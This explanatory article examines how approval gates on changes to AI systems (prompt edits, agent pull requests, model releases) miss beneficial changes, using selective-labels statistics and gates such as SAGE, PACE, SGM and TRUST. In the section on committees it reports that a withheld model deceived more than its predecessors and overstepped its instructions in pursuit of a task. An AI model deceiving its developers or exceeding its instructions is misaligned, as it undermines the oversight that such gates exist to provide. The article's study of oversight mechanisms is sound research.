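# Estimating what is lost when an approval gate rejects good changes to AI systems

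## Gates, rejected changes and missing outcomes

An approval gate is the step at which the developer of an AI system accepts or rejects a proposed change. The change may be as small as a reworded prompt or as large as a new model version, and the gate may be a person, a written rule, an automatic test or another AI model. Developers use gates because many changes that look like improvements aren't, and a bad one can do a lot of damage before anyone catches it. But gates also reject changes that would have helped. Those mistakes are hard to count because nobody uses a rejected change or sees what it would have done. Statisticians ran into the same difficulty in lending, bail and medicine, and call it the selective labels problem.

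### Three gates

Many AI agents keep a skill document, a file of standing instructions on workflow and tool use, and edit it as they work. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual gate on such edits, which scores the agent on a fixed set of validation tasks with the old and new documents and keeps the edit if the average score rises. The gate therefore accepts an edit that fixes six tasks and breaks five. When the set of tasks is small and noisy, some edits are accepted by luck, which is the error *SAGE* sets out to reduce. By the same logic, some good edits must be rejected by bad luck.

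For code, the gate is usually a reviewer. A coding agent submits a pull request (a packaged change that it asks a project to merge), and someone merges or closes it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 85.8% for 20,993 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 55.5% for 4,673 from the coding agent Devin, and 82.6% for human authors. Roughly 3,000 Codex changes and 2,000 Devin changes were not merged. Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly every pull request its engineers make, but according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a human still decides whether to approve each one.

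The largest changes go before a committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs before release, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees both. In September 2026 the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, relays the explanation from OpenAI's head of safety systems that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, deceived more than its predecessors, and was more prone to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. Reports differed on whether the model had been rejected or postponed. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote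 that the company would not release it, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), called the decision a delay. The distinction matters when counting rejections because a postponed change may still be released in some form and produce an outcome.

### The selective labels problem

Selective labels are data in which the outcome of a case appears only if an earlier decision allowed it to happen. The name comes from Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, who wanted to know whether machine predictions beat human judgement and found that the humans' own past choices had determined which outcomes anyone could look at. (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits a second 2017 paper, led by Kleinberg, alongside it.)

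Lending is the clearest example of why records of past decisions can be used to test a stricter approval rule but not a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that hoped to automate small loans, using its loan officers' past decisions as data. When the model rejected a loan that an officer had approved, he could check whether the borrower had repaid or defaulted. But when the model approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no outcome to check because the loan had never been made.

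In a bail decision, an American judge chooses whether to release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that jail at this stage should be for the people most likely to miss their court date or commit another crime. A judge can see whether a defendant turns up only after releasing them. A jailed defendant has no chance to miss the date, so a judge who jails someone harmless never finds out. Comparing lenient and strict judges offers one way round this.

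In medicine, a doctor decides whether to order a laboratory test, and the diagnosis is known only for patients who had one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies data sets that record every untested patient as healthy, which hides the fact that the outcome is missing. For example, doctors test women too little for cardiovascular disease, and a model trained on such records may recommend testing them less.

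### Notation and the two kinds of error

Four letters cover what is needed.

- *X* is everything the records show about a proposed change: its text, its size, which agent wrote it, how it scored on the automatic tests.
- *U* is what the reviewer knew and the records don't show, such as a hallway remark that the module is about to disappear.
- *A* is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.
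- *Y* is the value the change would have if adopted, compared with keeping the current system. Positive means better, negative means worse.

Every proposed change has a *Y*, whether or not it is adopted, but the developer observes *Y* only if *A* = 1. Rejecting a change leaves the system as it was, so the value of rejection is zero by definition and one *Y* per change is enough.

*Y* measures a change against the current system, so a bug fix that works perfectly but duplicates one merged yesterday has a *Y* of about zero, and rejecting it loses almost nothing. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, define the value of an update the same way, as the candidate's average score over the whole population of tasks minus the average score of the incumbent, the version now in place.

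*U* is the context that only the reviewer has. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between such context and the recorded features a model can use, and gives the example of a social worker who weighs what came up in a phone call. If reviewers reject changes because of *U*, approved and rejected changes that look identical in the records may differ systematically in value.

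Much of a code reviewer's reasoning seems to go unrecorded. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by AI agents, with two people classifying each one. They found a clear technical failure in 126 (35.7%), such as a broken test or a reviewer saying that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication, inactivity or replacement by a newer change. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for rejection. Scoring coding agents by their merge rate counts all of these pull requests as failures, which is how those hospital data sets treat untested patients.

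Some of these rejections may not be judgements in any useful sense. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 228 of 600 rejected agent pull requests, or 38%, closed without any meaningful human review, often after long inactivity. We still can't assume that this group was rejected by chance and is therefore about as good as the average proposal. A maintainer may have glanced at a title and moved on, which is also a decision, and that glance is part of *U*.

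With the letters in place the two errors are easy to state. A false approval is a change with *A* = 1 and *Y* < 0, and a false rejection is one with *A* = 0 and *Y* > 0. Take an imaginary gate that has handled 100 changes, approved 40 and rejected 60:

| | Approved (*A* = 1) | Rejected (*A* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Would improve the system (*Y* > 0) | Correct approvals: 34 | False rejections: **?** |
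| Would make it worse (*Y* < 0) | False approvals: 6 | Correct rejections: **?** |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

(The table leaves out changes that make no difference either way.) The right-hand column has a total and nothing else. The recall of the gate is the share of beneficial changes that it approves:

$$\text{recall} = P(A=1 \mid Y>0) = \frac{\text{correct approvals}}{\text{correct approvals} + \text{false rejections}}$$

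The numerator of recall is 34. The denominator is between 34, if all 60 rejected changes were bad, and 94, if all of them were good, so recall is between 36% and 100%. Without more information about the rejected changes, further analysis of the left-hand column cannot narrow that range.

Gao and colleagues call the same quantity the true evolution rate. They define it as the proportion of improving candidates that the gate accepts over a run of self-improvement, averaged over possible runs. A run with no improving candidates counts as zero.

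A gate can avoid false approvals by rejecting everything, or avoid false rejections by approving everything. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a change may be any program, no procedure that always finishes can guarantee both that it never accepts a non-improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. A better gate therefore cannot eliminate the problem of missed improvements in every case. The proof relies on self-referential constructions that an ordinary prompt edit is unlikely to resemble, so it gives no error rate for working gates.

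### Why false rejections leave no trace

False approvals tend to surface because the system fails, users complain, and an engineer reverts the change, which leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company that mandated a doubling of output with AI tools and achieved it. The load on each reviewer also roughly doubled, but the share of changes that engineers later reverted held steady, which is decent evidence that approvals had not become much more careless. The company had no corresponding figure for the changes its reviewers rejected, because nobody routinely goes back to reverse rejections.

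Harmful changes that pass the gate can also go unnoticed if the average result is good. Wang and colleagues found accepted edits that raised the overall score while breaking up to 42.8% of the tasks the agent could already solve. Because those edits were running, a closer look at the same tasks was enough to expose the harm. A deployed system's logs contain no such evidence about a change that was rejected and never deployed.

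The two kinds of mistake also hurt different people. D'Amour points out that in lending, the observable mistakes reduce the lender's profits, while the unobservable ones fall mostly on applicants who would have repaid. Those applicants at least know they were refused. When a gate rejects a better version of an AI system, the users usually don't know that anyone proposed it, so they can't complain. Reviewers can therefore expect to hear about bad approvals but not about bad rejections, which pushes them fairly strongly towards strictness even if nobody intends it.

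### How AI changes differ from loans and bail

Software copies exactly, so a developer can store a rejected prompt or patch and run it later in a test environment, on the same tasks as the version that stayed in place and as many times as the budget allows. This comes close to seeing both outcomes of a decision, which a judge can't do because the same defendant can't be both jailed and released. If the gate is an automatic test, the developer can also rerun it on old proposals with a different threshold. D'Amour calls this backtesting and notes that human decisions don't permit it, because a loan officer who has decided a case with an AI's advice can't go back and decide it again without that advice.

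Some of the missing outcomes of rejected changes can be recovered, and at least one group has done so. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn to trade in a simulated market and rewrite their own skill documents. After the gate had made its choice, they tested every candidate document, including the rejected ones, on market episodes that had played no part in the choice. With safeguards switched on, the gate's recall was 41.9%. A bank would struggle to calculate the same figure for its loan applicants without lending to some of those it would otherwise refuse.

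Test results can differ from results in deployment, though, and the same experiment gives some idea of the gap. The gate's own validation results agreed with the held-out results only about 56% of the time, even though both came from simulations of the same kind of market. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish selective labels from measurement error, where the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the one people care about. Re-testing replaces some of the first problem with some of the second, because it fills in the missing outcome with a test score. Moser and colleagues show that a proxy can mislead badly over time, since a chain of accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. The gap between testing and deployment is probably widest for whole models. OpenAI can rerun its alignment tests on GPT-6.1 Astra for as long as it keeps a copy, but those tests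 don't show how the public would have used the model or how it would have behaved with them.

Changes to AI systems also depend on one another, while loans mostly don't. The methods D'Amour discusses assume that decisions on other cases don't affect the outcome of a given case, which is reasonable for two strangers applying for credit. In a self-improving agent, each approval replaces the incumbent that later candidates have to beat, and Gao and colleagues note that a different gate would also have led to different candidates in later rounds. A prompt edit rejected in round 3 might have helped a lot at the time but be useless by round 30 because another edit has fixed the same fault. A developer who tests the rejected edit against the round 30 system will correctly find that it doesn't help now, but may wrongly conclude that rejecting it did no harm.

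## Why a strict gate looks good on its own records

### One thousand changes and two gates

Suppose an imaginary developer's agents propose 1,000 changes in a year. If adopted, 400 of them would each improve the system by 2 units, and the other 600 would each make it worse by 3. (A unit can be anything that adds up, such as extra tasks solved per day.) Nobody knows in advance which are which. A strict gate approves 100 changes, of which 95 are beneficial and 5 harmful. A looser gate approves the same 100 and another 200, of which 160 are beneficial and 40 harmful.

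The value of a gate is the total value of what it approves, with every rejection counted as zero. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-Sided Feedback*, define the value of a lending rule in the same way. Averaged over all proposals, the value is

$$V = E[Y \cdot A]$$

The strict gate's total is 95 × 2 − 5 × 3 = 175 units, and the looser gate's is 255 × 2 − 45 × 3 = 375 units.

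| | Strict gate | Looser gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful approvals | 5 (5%) | 45 (15%) |
| Average value per approval | +1.75 | +1.25 |
| Total value of approvals | 175 | 375 |
| Beneficial changes rejected | 305 | 145 |
| Harmful changes rejected | 595 | 555 |

A developer who runs the strict gate can fill in only the first four rows of its column. The gate appears to be right 95% of the time. The 375 figure depends on 200 changes that the developer rejected, so it is not in the records.

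If the developer runs the looser gate, engineers who deal with 45 harmful changes a year may well ask for tighter review, which would lose 200 units a year. The developer could at least work out that loss, because the 200 extra changes are running. A looser gate isn't always better, though, since approving all 1,000 changes would lose 1,000 units.

### Scoring a gate by its approvals

The simplest mistake is to judge a gate by the share of its approvals that turn out well. Research on gates usually reports the share that turn out badly. Gao and colleagues call theirs the false evolution rate, the expected proportion of accepted updates that lose more than a set tolerance. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tests a gate for updates to prediction models, including clinical ones. It counts an accepted update as a false improvement if the updated model does no better than the old one on data set aside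 from the start. On 11 new datasets, the rate of false improvements was 19.1% under a rule that accepted any gain in validation score and 1.1% under the gate.

These are good measures of false approvals, but any gate can improve its score by approving less. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a comparison gate called SGM-B accepted no updates in any of six settings. It scored 0% for bad approvals, and its gain was zero. The score is 0% because the formula divides by the number of approvals, or by one if there are none. Sunaryono's upper limit on the false-improvement rate uses the opposite convention and gives a gate with no approvals the worst possible value, 100%. That seems sensible, since there is no evidence that such a gate's approvals are safe.

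Average value per approval has the same flaw. Sunaryono reports that updates deployed by BRIDGE gained 1.8 to 3.1 times as much on average as those deployed by the simpler rule. Blocking harmful updates raises that average, but so does blocking small real improvements. Among updates that the simpler rule accepted on a validation gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, so 36% to 62% were real. In the example, the strict gate's approvals are worth 40% more on average than the looser gate's, but less than half as much in total.

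The share of approved changes that are beneficial also depends on the agents proposing them. Suppose the agents improve, so that 800 of the next 1,000 changes are beneficial, while the strict gate approves the same fractions of beneficial and harmful changes as before. It now approves 190 beneficial changes and about 2 harmful ones. The harmful share of approvals drops from 5% to about 1%, which looks like the result of more careful reviewing. Meanwhile, the number of beneficial changes the gate rejects doubles to 610.

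This way of scoring normally favours the stricter gate, which is sometimes the better one. If each harmful change did 10 units of harm instead of 3, for example, the strict gate would be worth 140 and the looser gate 60. But the share of bad approvals stays at 5% for the strict gate and 15% for the looser one however much harm a bad approval does, so it can't show when the strict gate is better.

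One remedy is to also report how the system's performance changed. *PACE* (2026) proposes a gate, also called PACE, that accepts an edit only after enough statistical evidence has accumulated. The paper reports the shares of false and harmful changes among those accepted, and also the change in the agent's accuracy from start to finish. In one experiment, the researchers planted a harmful instruction in the agent that the proposer could remove for a large and known gain, so a gate that avoided errors by rejecting every change would fail the test.

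### Treating rejected changes like approved ones

A developer who sees this problem may try to predict the missing outcomes. The obvious method is to train a model on approved changes, so that it learns to predict value from the recorded features, and then apply it to the rejected ones. But as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out, a model trained this way answers a different question. It estimates how well a change with these features does *given that a reviewer chose to approve it*. For changes with recorded features *X*, the size of the mistake is

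$$b(X) = E[Y \mid X, A=1] - E[Y \mid X, A=0]$$

The first term is the average value of approved changes with those features, and the second is the average value of rejected ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use the same difference, with the sign reversed and a yes-or-no outcome. They set limits on how large the difference could be, rather than assuming it is zero, and work out what follows from those limits.

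If reviewers hold good information that the records lack, *b* is positive, the rejected changes are worse than the model predicts, and the gate is better. In the example, the 100 approved changes were worth 1.75 units on average and 95% of them were beneficial. If the records contain nothing that distinguishes one change from another, the model predicts that the 900 rejected changes were just as good, so the strict gate rejected 855 good changes and lost 1,575 units of value. The gate actually rejected 305 good changes, and adopting all 900 rejected changes would have *lost* 1,175 units, or about 1.31 each. The model estimates the gate's recall at 10%, but it is really 24%. The gate is still too strict, but a developer who trusted the model's estimates would approve every change and do far more damage than the gate did.

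Richer records shrink *b*, but don't eliminate it as long as reviewers act on something unrecorded. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, work through the case of police searches. Officers search people who behave suspiciously, and the data don't record the behaviour. An algorithm trained on those searches will therefore predict too much contraband in the general population. The exaggeration gets smaller as officers search more people, and disappears if they search everyone. For an approval gate, with *e*(*X*) as the approval probability, the relationship is

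$$E[Y \mid X, A=1] - E[Y \mid X] = (1 - e(X)) \, b(X)$$

In the example, the model overrates the average proposal by 2.75 units if trained on the strict gate's approvals and by 2.25 if trained on the looser gate's.

This leads to what Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. A manager who is prejudiced against a group hires only its outstanding applicants, so an algorithm trained on the performance of past hires will rate that group more favourably than if the manager had been fair. Similarly, if reviewers distrust one coding agent and approve only its best work, a model trained on the performance of approved changes will overrate that agent.

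Similar mistakes occur in fields with much longer records. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that tests of credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants misstate both their accuracy and their fairness for applicants as a whole. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have since 1983 studied a closely related problem called verification bias, in which a diagnostic test can look more or less accurate than it is because only selected patients go on to have the definitive test. Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded information, a standard credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes, but a large enough difference between selected and unselected applicants would remove that gap.

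Testing the model on more approved cases won't expose the problem. *Learning under selective labels* used data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate and outcomes are known only for those calls. The researchers altered the data so that staff dropped all but the most suspicious calls and every dropped call was harmless. A model trained on the investigated calls failed to recognise the dropped ones as harmless, but the failure appeared only after the researchers added dropped calls to the test.

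The error can also go in the opposite direction. Some developers record every rejection as a failure to fill in the missing outcomes, or train an AI reviewer to copy past decisions. Rambachan and Roth show that either choice can bring back the familiar result in which the algorithm inherits the prejudice in those decisions. If rejections count as failures, the gate's recall is 100% by definition. Chang and Wiens show that counting them this way also understates the success rates of groups that are rarely approved. Suppose half of the changes from each of two agents are beneficial, and the gate approves 60% of one agent's changes and 20% of the other's without regard to quality. The recorded success rates will be 30% and 10%.

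Reviewers' private information can also be worthless. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that judges deciding on bail tend to treat noise as signal. If a reviewer's unrecorded reasons are pure noise, *b* is zero and the simple model is right. If reviewers turn down unfamiliar ideas and those ideas are better than average, *b* is negative and the rejected changes are better than they look. For human code review, *b* is probably positive because maintainers often know things about a project that aren't in the records, but it may not be positive for every kind of change.

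An automatic gate that decides only on recorded scores uses no private information, but it also makes the same decision on any two changes with identical scores. For the scores it rejects, the first term in the formula for *b* therefore doesn't exist, and any prediction must be extrapolated from changes that scored higher.

### Retraining a gate on the outcomes it allowed

Some gates are themselves models, and a developer may retrain them on the results of the changes they approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that this retraining can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if the stream of cases never changes.

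Their proof uses a small example that is easy to apply to AI changes. Suppose 10% of proposals are prompt edits, 90% are code edits, and all of them are beneficial. The gate has one adjustable number, which can't go below zero. Raising it increases the gate's estimate that prompt edits will succeed and lowers its estimate for code edits. If the gate were retrained on the outcomes of all proposals, the number would be set to zero and the gate would approve everything. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the gate approves only prompt edits. These all succeed, so retraining on them pushes the number to its maximum, where the gate's estimate for code edits is as low as it can be. The gate will keep rejecting 90% of proposals for as long as it runs, all of them beneficial, and its record will show no bad approvals.

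A real gate has more than one adjustable parameter, so the success of prompt edits need not lower its estimate of code edits. But it would still have no outcomes for code edits, so its initial estimate of them could stay the same however much it is retrained.

This error tends to make a gate too strict over time, because retraining can correct bad approvals but not bad rejections, since rejected changes produce no outcomes to learn from. Suppose the strict gate in the 1,000-change example had learned from unlucky early outcomes to reject changes with whatever the 200 extra changes have in common. It would forgo 200 units a year, and its rate of harmful approvals would stay at 5%.

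Retraining can make a gate too lenient for a while. A model trained on the choices of well-informed reviewers will overestimate the changes they rejected, and if it replaces them, it will approve too many. But those changes run, some do harm, and the next version of the model is trained on the results. Excessive strictness, by contrast, lasts until somebody releases or tests a few of the rejected changes.

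A strict gate may also change what gets proposed. Valdrighi and colleagues study populations that respond to the model judging them, such as loan applicants who adjust their finances to win approval. Similarly, an agent that learns from the gate's decisions may stop proposing code edits. Even the rejected changes would then not show the developer what they were missing.

### Four quantities to estimate

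A developer who asks what they lose by using a strict gate could mean any of four quantities. These have different values in the example and require different evidence.

The narrowest quantity is the value of one rejected change, which matters when somebody wants to revive a particular proposal. In the example it is either +2 or −3. The average over all 900 changes that the strict gate rejected is −1.31, but this doesn't vindicate the gate, because those changes can still include a group worth accepting.

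The value of an individual change is also hard to measure. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent adopted edits to its memory while researchers recorded what the gate would have decided. The gate would have rejected two of the three edits, for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. But on held-out tasks, all three resulting versions beat the original by 14.5 to 18.0 points. Two runs of an unchanged agent on the gate's small set of tasks could differ by about 11 or 12 points, which is enough to explain both rejections.

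Recall is 24% for the strict gate and 64% for the looser one. It is useful for comparing gates that face the same proposals, but it ignores false approvals, so a gate that approves everything has 100% recall even if it loses 1,000 units. Recall also gives every improvement the same weight. If the 305 good changes that the strict gate missed had been worth 0.2 units each instead of 2, the missed benefit would fall from 610 units to 61, but recall would be the same. This could easily matter in practice because large improvements are easier to recognise. Sunaryono found that at most 4% of accepted updates were false when the validation gain was above two points, so a sensible gate can approve most updates with gains that large and will tend to miss smaller improvements.

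To decide whether to loosen a gate, the developer needs the value of the marginal changes, meaning those that one gate would approve and the other would reject. With *L* for the looser gate and *S* for the strict one,

$$V_L - V_S = E[Y \cdot (A_L - A_S)]$$

Changes that both gates treat alike don't affect the comparison. In the example, this leaves 200 changes worth 200 units in total, or an average of +1 each. One in five is harmful, which is four times the strict gate's usual rate, but as a group they are still well worth approving. The developer needs outcomes for changes near the boundary, but it doesn't need to know anything about the other 700 rejected changes. It can't rely on the averages it might already have, +1.75 for approved changes and −1.31 for rejected ones, because neither is close to +1.

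All of these quantities treat a rejection as final. The long-run loss is the difference between where the system ends up under one gate and where it would have ended up under another. It can be much smaller than the sum of the missed improvements, because good ideas are often proposed again. Suppose a beneficial change would deliver its 2 units evenly over a year, but the gate rejects it and approves an equivalent change three months later. The loss is then half a unit. If that happened with all 305 good changes that the strict gate rejected, the total loss would be about 153 units instead of 610.

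Some systems, such as the agent in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), generate one new candidate whenever the gate rejects the first. The paper calculates that a change with a true gain of 1 point passes a single attempt 81% of the time, and one with a true loss of 1.5 points passes 10% of the time. If the second candidate had the same true effect as the first and random errors in the two tests were independent, the probability of missing the gain would drop from 19% to under 4%, but the probability of accepting the loss would rise from 10% to 19%.

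Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that repeated proposals can make up for a very strict gate. In their six settings, the PACE gate accepted only 4% to 16% of improving candidates, yet the agent's final gain averaged 22.4 percentage points. A greedy gate that accepted anything with a higher validation score approved far more of the improvements, but the average gain was only 23.6 points, partly because it also let in many bad updates. But recall, the share of improving candidates accepted, counts every attempt. If an agent proposes much the same fix in ten successive rounds and the gate accepts it only in the tenth, recall is 10%, but the system has lost nine rounds of benefit from one improvement, not nine improvements.

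The long-run loss can also be larger than the sum of the losses from each rejected change. A rejected change may have made others possible that nobody will now propose, and an agent that takes a rejection as a reason to abandon the idea won't resubmit it.

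## How statistical gates decide, and how many improvements they miss

Most gates on self-improving agents are short formulas that compare the validation scores of the old and new versions. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published four gates (SGM, PACE, SAGE and TRUST) to replace the simplest formula because it approves too many bad edits. All four require more evidence to approve an edit, so they also tend to reject more good edits.

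### The greedy rule and the paired test

The greedy rule keeps any edit that scores higher than the current version. If the two versions are equally good, the new one still scores higher nearly half the time, so an agent that tries hundreds of edits on the same tasks keeps many that scored higher by luck. *PACE* reports an experiment with small Qwen models in which the agent's answers varied from run to run and there was no large improvement to find. The greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

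A paired test runs both versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where their results differ. A win is a task that the new version solves and the old one fails, and a loss is the reverse. If the edit makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to be a win or a loss, which makes it possible to calculate how often chance alone would produce a record at least as good as the one observed. Wang and colleagues compare a record of five wins and three losses, which chance would match or beat 36% of the time, with one of eight wins and no losses, which it would match 0.4% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, an edit with no losses still needs at least five wins to pass. An edit that fixes four tasks and breaks none is therefore rejected, even if it is a real improvement.

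SAGE, the gate that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for regressions, which are tasks the agent could solve before the edit but not after it. If a regression counts double, the evidence has to show that the new version wins more than two thirds of the tasks where the two versions' results differ, instead of more than half. An edit with no losses then needs eight wins to pass at the 5% level. SAGE also caps the share of already-solved tasks that an edit may break, and keeps the old version unless the edit meets every condition.

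In all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, SAGE finished with a higher score than the greedy rule, by an average of 8.7 points. It broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of them and the same share in the other. The paired comparison accounted for about 6.2 of the 8.7 points and the significance test for the other 2.5. Wang and colleagues don't report how many good edits SAGE rejected, and they acknowledge that a count of wins and losses can miss a small but consistent improvement. Still, on these benchmarks, accepting bad edits seems to have lowered the greedy rule's scores more than rejecting any good ones lowered SAGE's.

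### E-values and PACE

An ordinary paired test has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because a gate that checked the result after every task and stopped as soon as it looked good would have many more chances to approve an edit by luck. PACE solves this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, each time the two versions' results differ, bets half of what it has on the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The gate approves the edit if the total reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

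The running total is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the edit is no better than the current version. In that case, the total can reach 20 at most one time in 20, because reaching it more often would push the average above 1. The gate therefore has at most a 5% chance of approving such an edit, however often it checks.

Seven wins in a row bring the total to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so PACE needs eight straight wins where the ordinary paired test needs five. It needs three more because it allows testing to stop at any time. A single early loss raises its requirement to ten wins.

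When the gate always bets half its money, the total tends to grow only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the differing tasks. An edit that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but the total will usually shrink as testing goes on, so a larger test set doesn't help much. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, found the same problem in a simulated gate that always bet a fifth of its money. Its evidence was not expected to grow for the two smaller sizes of improvement they simulated.

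PACE works best when the gain is large. In one experiment with a true gain of about 18 points, the agent ended up 14 points better under PACE, with no bad approvals. The greedy rule captured the full 18 points, but 17% of the edits it approved were harmful. *PACE* advises against using the gate if real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would be worse than approving a bad edit. The gate's 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that proposes 100 useless edits could have five approved on average.

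### Error budgets, SGM and TRUST

SGM, short for Statistical Gödel Machine, limits the chance of making even one bad approval in the whole run. It does this with an error budget, which is a total chance of error that the gate divides among its attempts. In one of the schedules that Wu and colleagues describe, attempt number *k* gets

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

where δ is the total budget. If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the shares never add up to more than 5% however long the run lasts. If the gate uses e-values, the first edit has to reach 40 and the tenth has to reach 2,200.

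The tenth edit therefore faces a much harder test than the first, even if it is just as good. Wu and colleagues calculated that their gate would approve one simulated improvement 28.7% of the time with the full 5% allowance, but only 4.6% with the tenth attempt's share. No test with the same share and the same 512 observations could have approved it more than 14.6% of the time.

They also simulated whole runs. In one setting, SGM approved 5.0 beneficial edits per run, compared with 5.4 for a gate that gave every edit the full 5%, and needed about 20% more test results. SGM made fewer bad approvals, but nearly all the ones it avoided were of edits that made no difference, not harmful ones. Its final performance was lower in all four settings. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt is capped, a gate with a fixed lifetime budget will eventually stop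 approving anything.

SGM can approve a large improvement if it has enough data. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and compared each candidate with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second had 401 wins and 405 losses, and the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, the rejected candidate was 0.04 points better than the current version, so rejecting it lost almost nothing.

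TRUST, the gate proposed by Gao and colleagues, is more lenient in two ways. It limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of approvals that are bad, instead of the chance of making any bad approval. It also tolerates small losses, which in the main experiments meant anything under 10 points.

1. The gate sets aside part of its error budget for the new edit. With a budget of 30% and 30 rounds, the default is 1% per round, so the first edit's e-value has to reach 100.
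2. A language model reads the edit and the history of earlier rounds, and can raise or lower that amount.
3. The gate tests both versions on up to 40 tasks, and asks for somewhat stronger results when it reuses tasks from earlier rounds.
4. If the edit passes, later edits face a lower bar, because one bad approval would now be a smaller share of the total. With the default amounts, the bar drops to 50 after one approval and to 20 after four.

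The tolerated loss also makes ties count as evidence. PACE ignores ties, but under TRUST each tie raises the e-value slightly, because equal performance on a task is some evidence that the new version is not 10 points worse. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, an edit with five wins, 35 ties and no losses would reach an e-value of 100 in the first round. Under PACE, the same edit would reach only 7.6, well short of 20.

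When Gao and colleagues set this tolerance to zero in one of their settings, TRUST approved no edits. *PACE* describes a similar failure in a rule that spread its error budget over many rounds. At a 1% error level, that rule missed the only real improvement available, worth more than 50 points, while PACE approved it.

### The chance of approving a 3-point gain

Small test sets make a gate strict even without a budget for the whole run. Suppose an edit fixes 9% of tasks and breaks 6%, raising an agent's true success rate by 3 percentage points. The gate tests each version once on the same 200 tasks, chosen randomly and independently, and marks each answer right or wrong. On average, the edited version will have 18 wins, 12 losses and 170 ties against the original.

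So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, give approximate formulas for the chance of approval:

$$P_{\text{greedy}} \approx \Phi(z), \qquad P_{\text{paired}} \approx \Phi(z - z_\alpha), \qquad z = \frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

Here *g* is the true gain, *n* is the number of tasks, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For a 5% threshold, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645. In the example, σ is √(0.15 − 0.03²), or 0.386, and *z* is 0.03 × 14.14 / 0.386, or 1.10. The paired test approves the edit with probability Φ(−0.55), or 29%. The greedy rule approves it with probability 86%, or 84% after accounting for tied scores, which it rejects.

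The table gives the chance of approval for this edit, an edit that leaves the agent's overall score unchanged, and an edit that makes the agent 3 points worse. In all three cases, the two versions differ on 15% of tasks. The PACE row assumes exactly 30 differing tasks. The last row uses the share of a 5% budget that SGM's schedule gives to a tenth attempt.

| Gate | 3 points better | No difference | 3 points worse |
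|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 84% | 46% | 12% |
| Paired test at 5% | 29% | 5% | 0.3% |
| PACE | 18% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Paired test at 0.045% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The stricter gates are all very good at stopping the harmful edit, but they also reject most of the useful ones, partly because they reject any edit when the evidence is inconclusive. Out of 100 edits that are each 3 points better, the paired test would approve about 29 and reject 71. Around 55 of those 71 would have scored higher than the current version, but not by enough to rule out luck. A log that records only approvals and rejections does not distinguish edits with too little evidence from edits that clearly failed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a later system, built partly on SGM, that uses a separate label, "no solution found", when it abstains.

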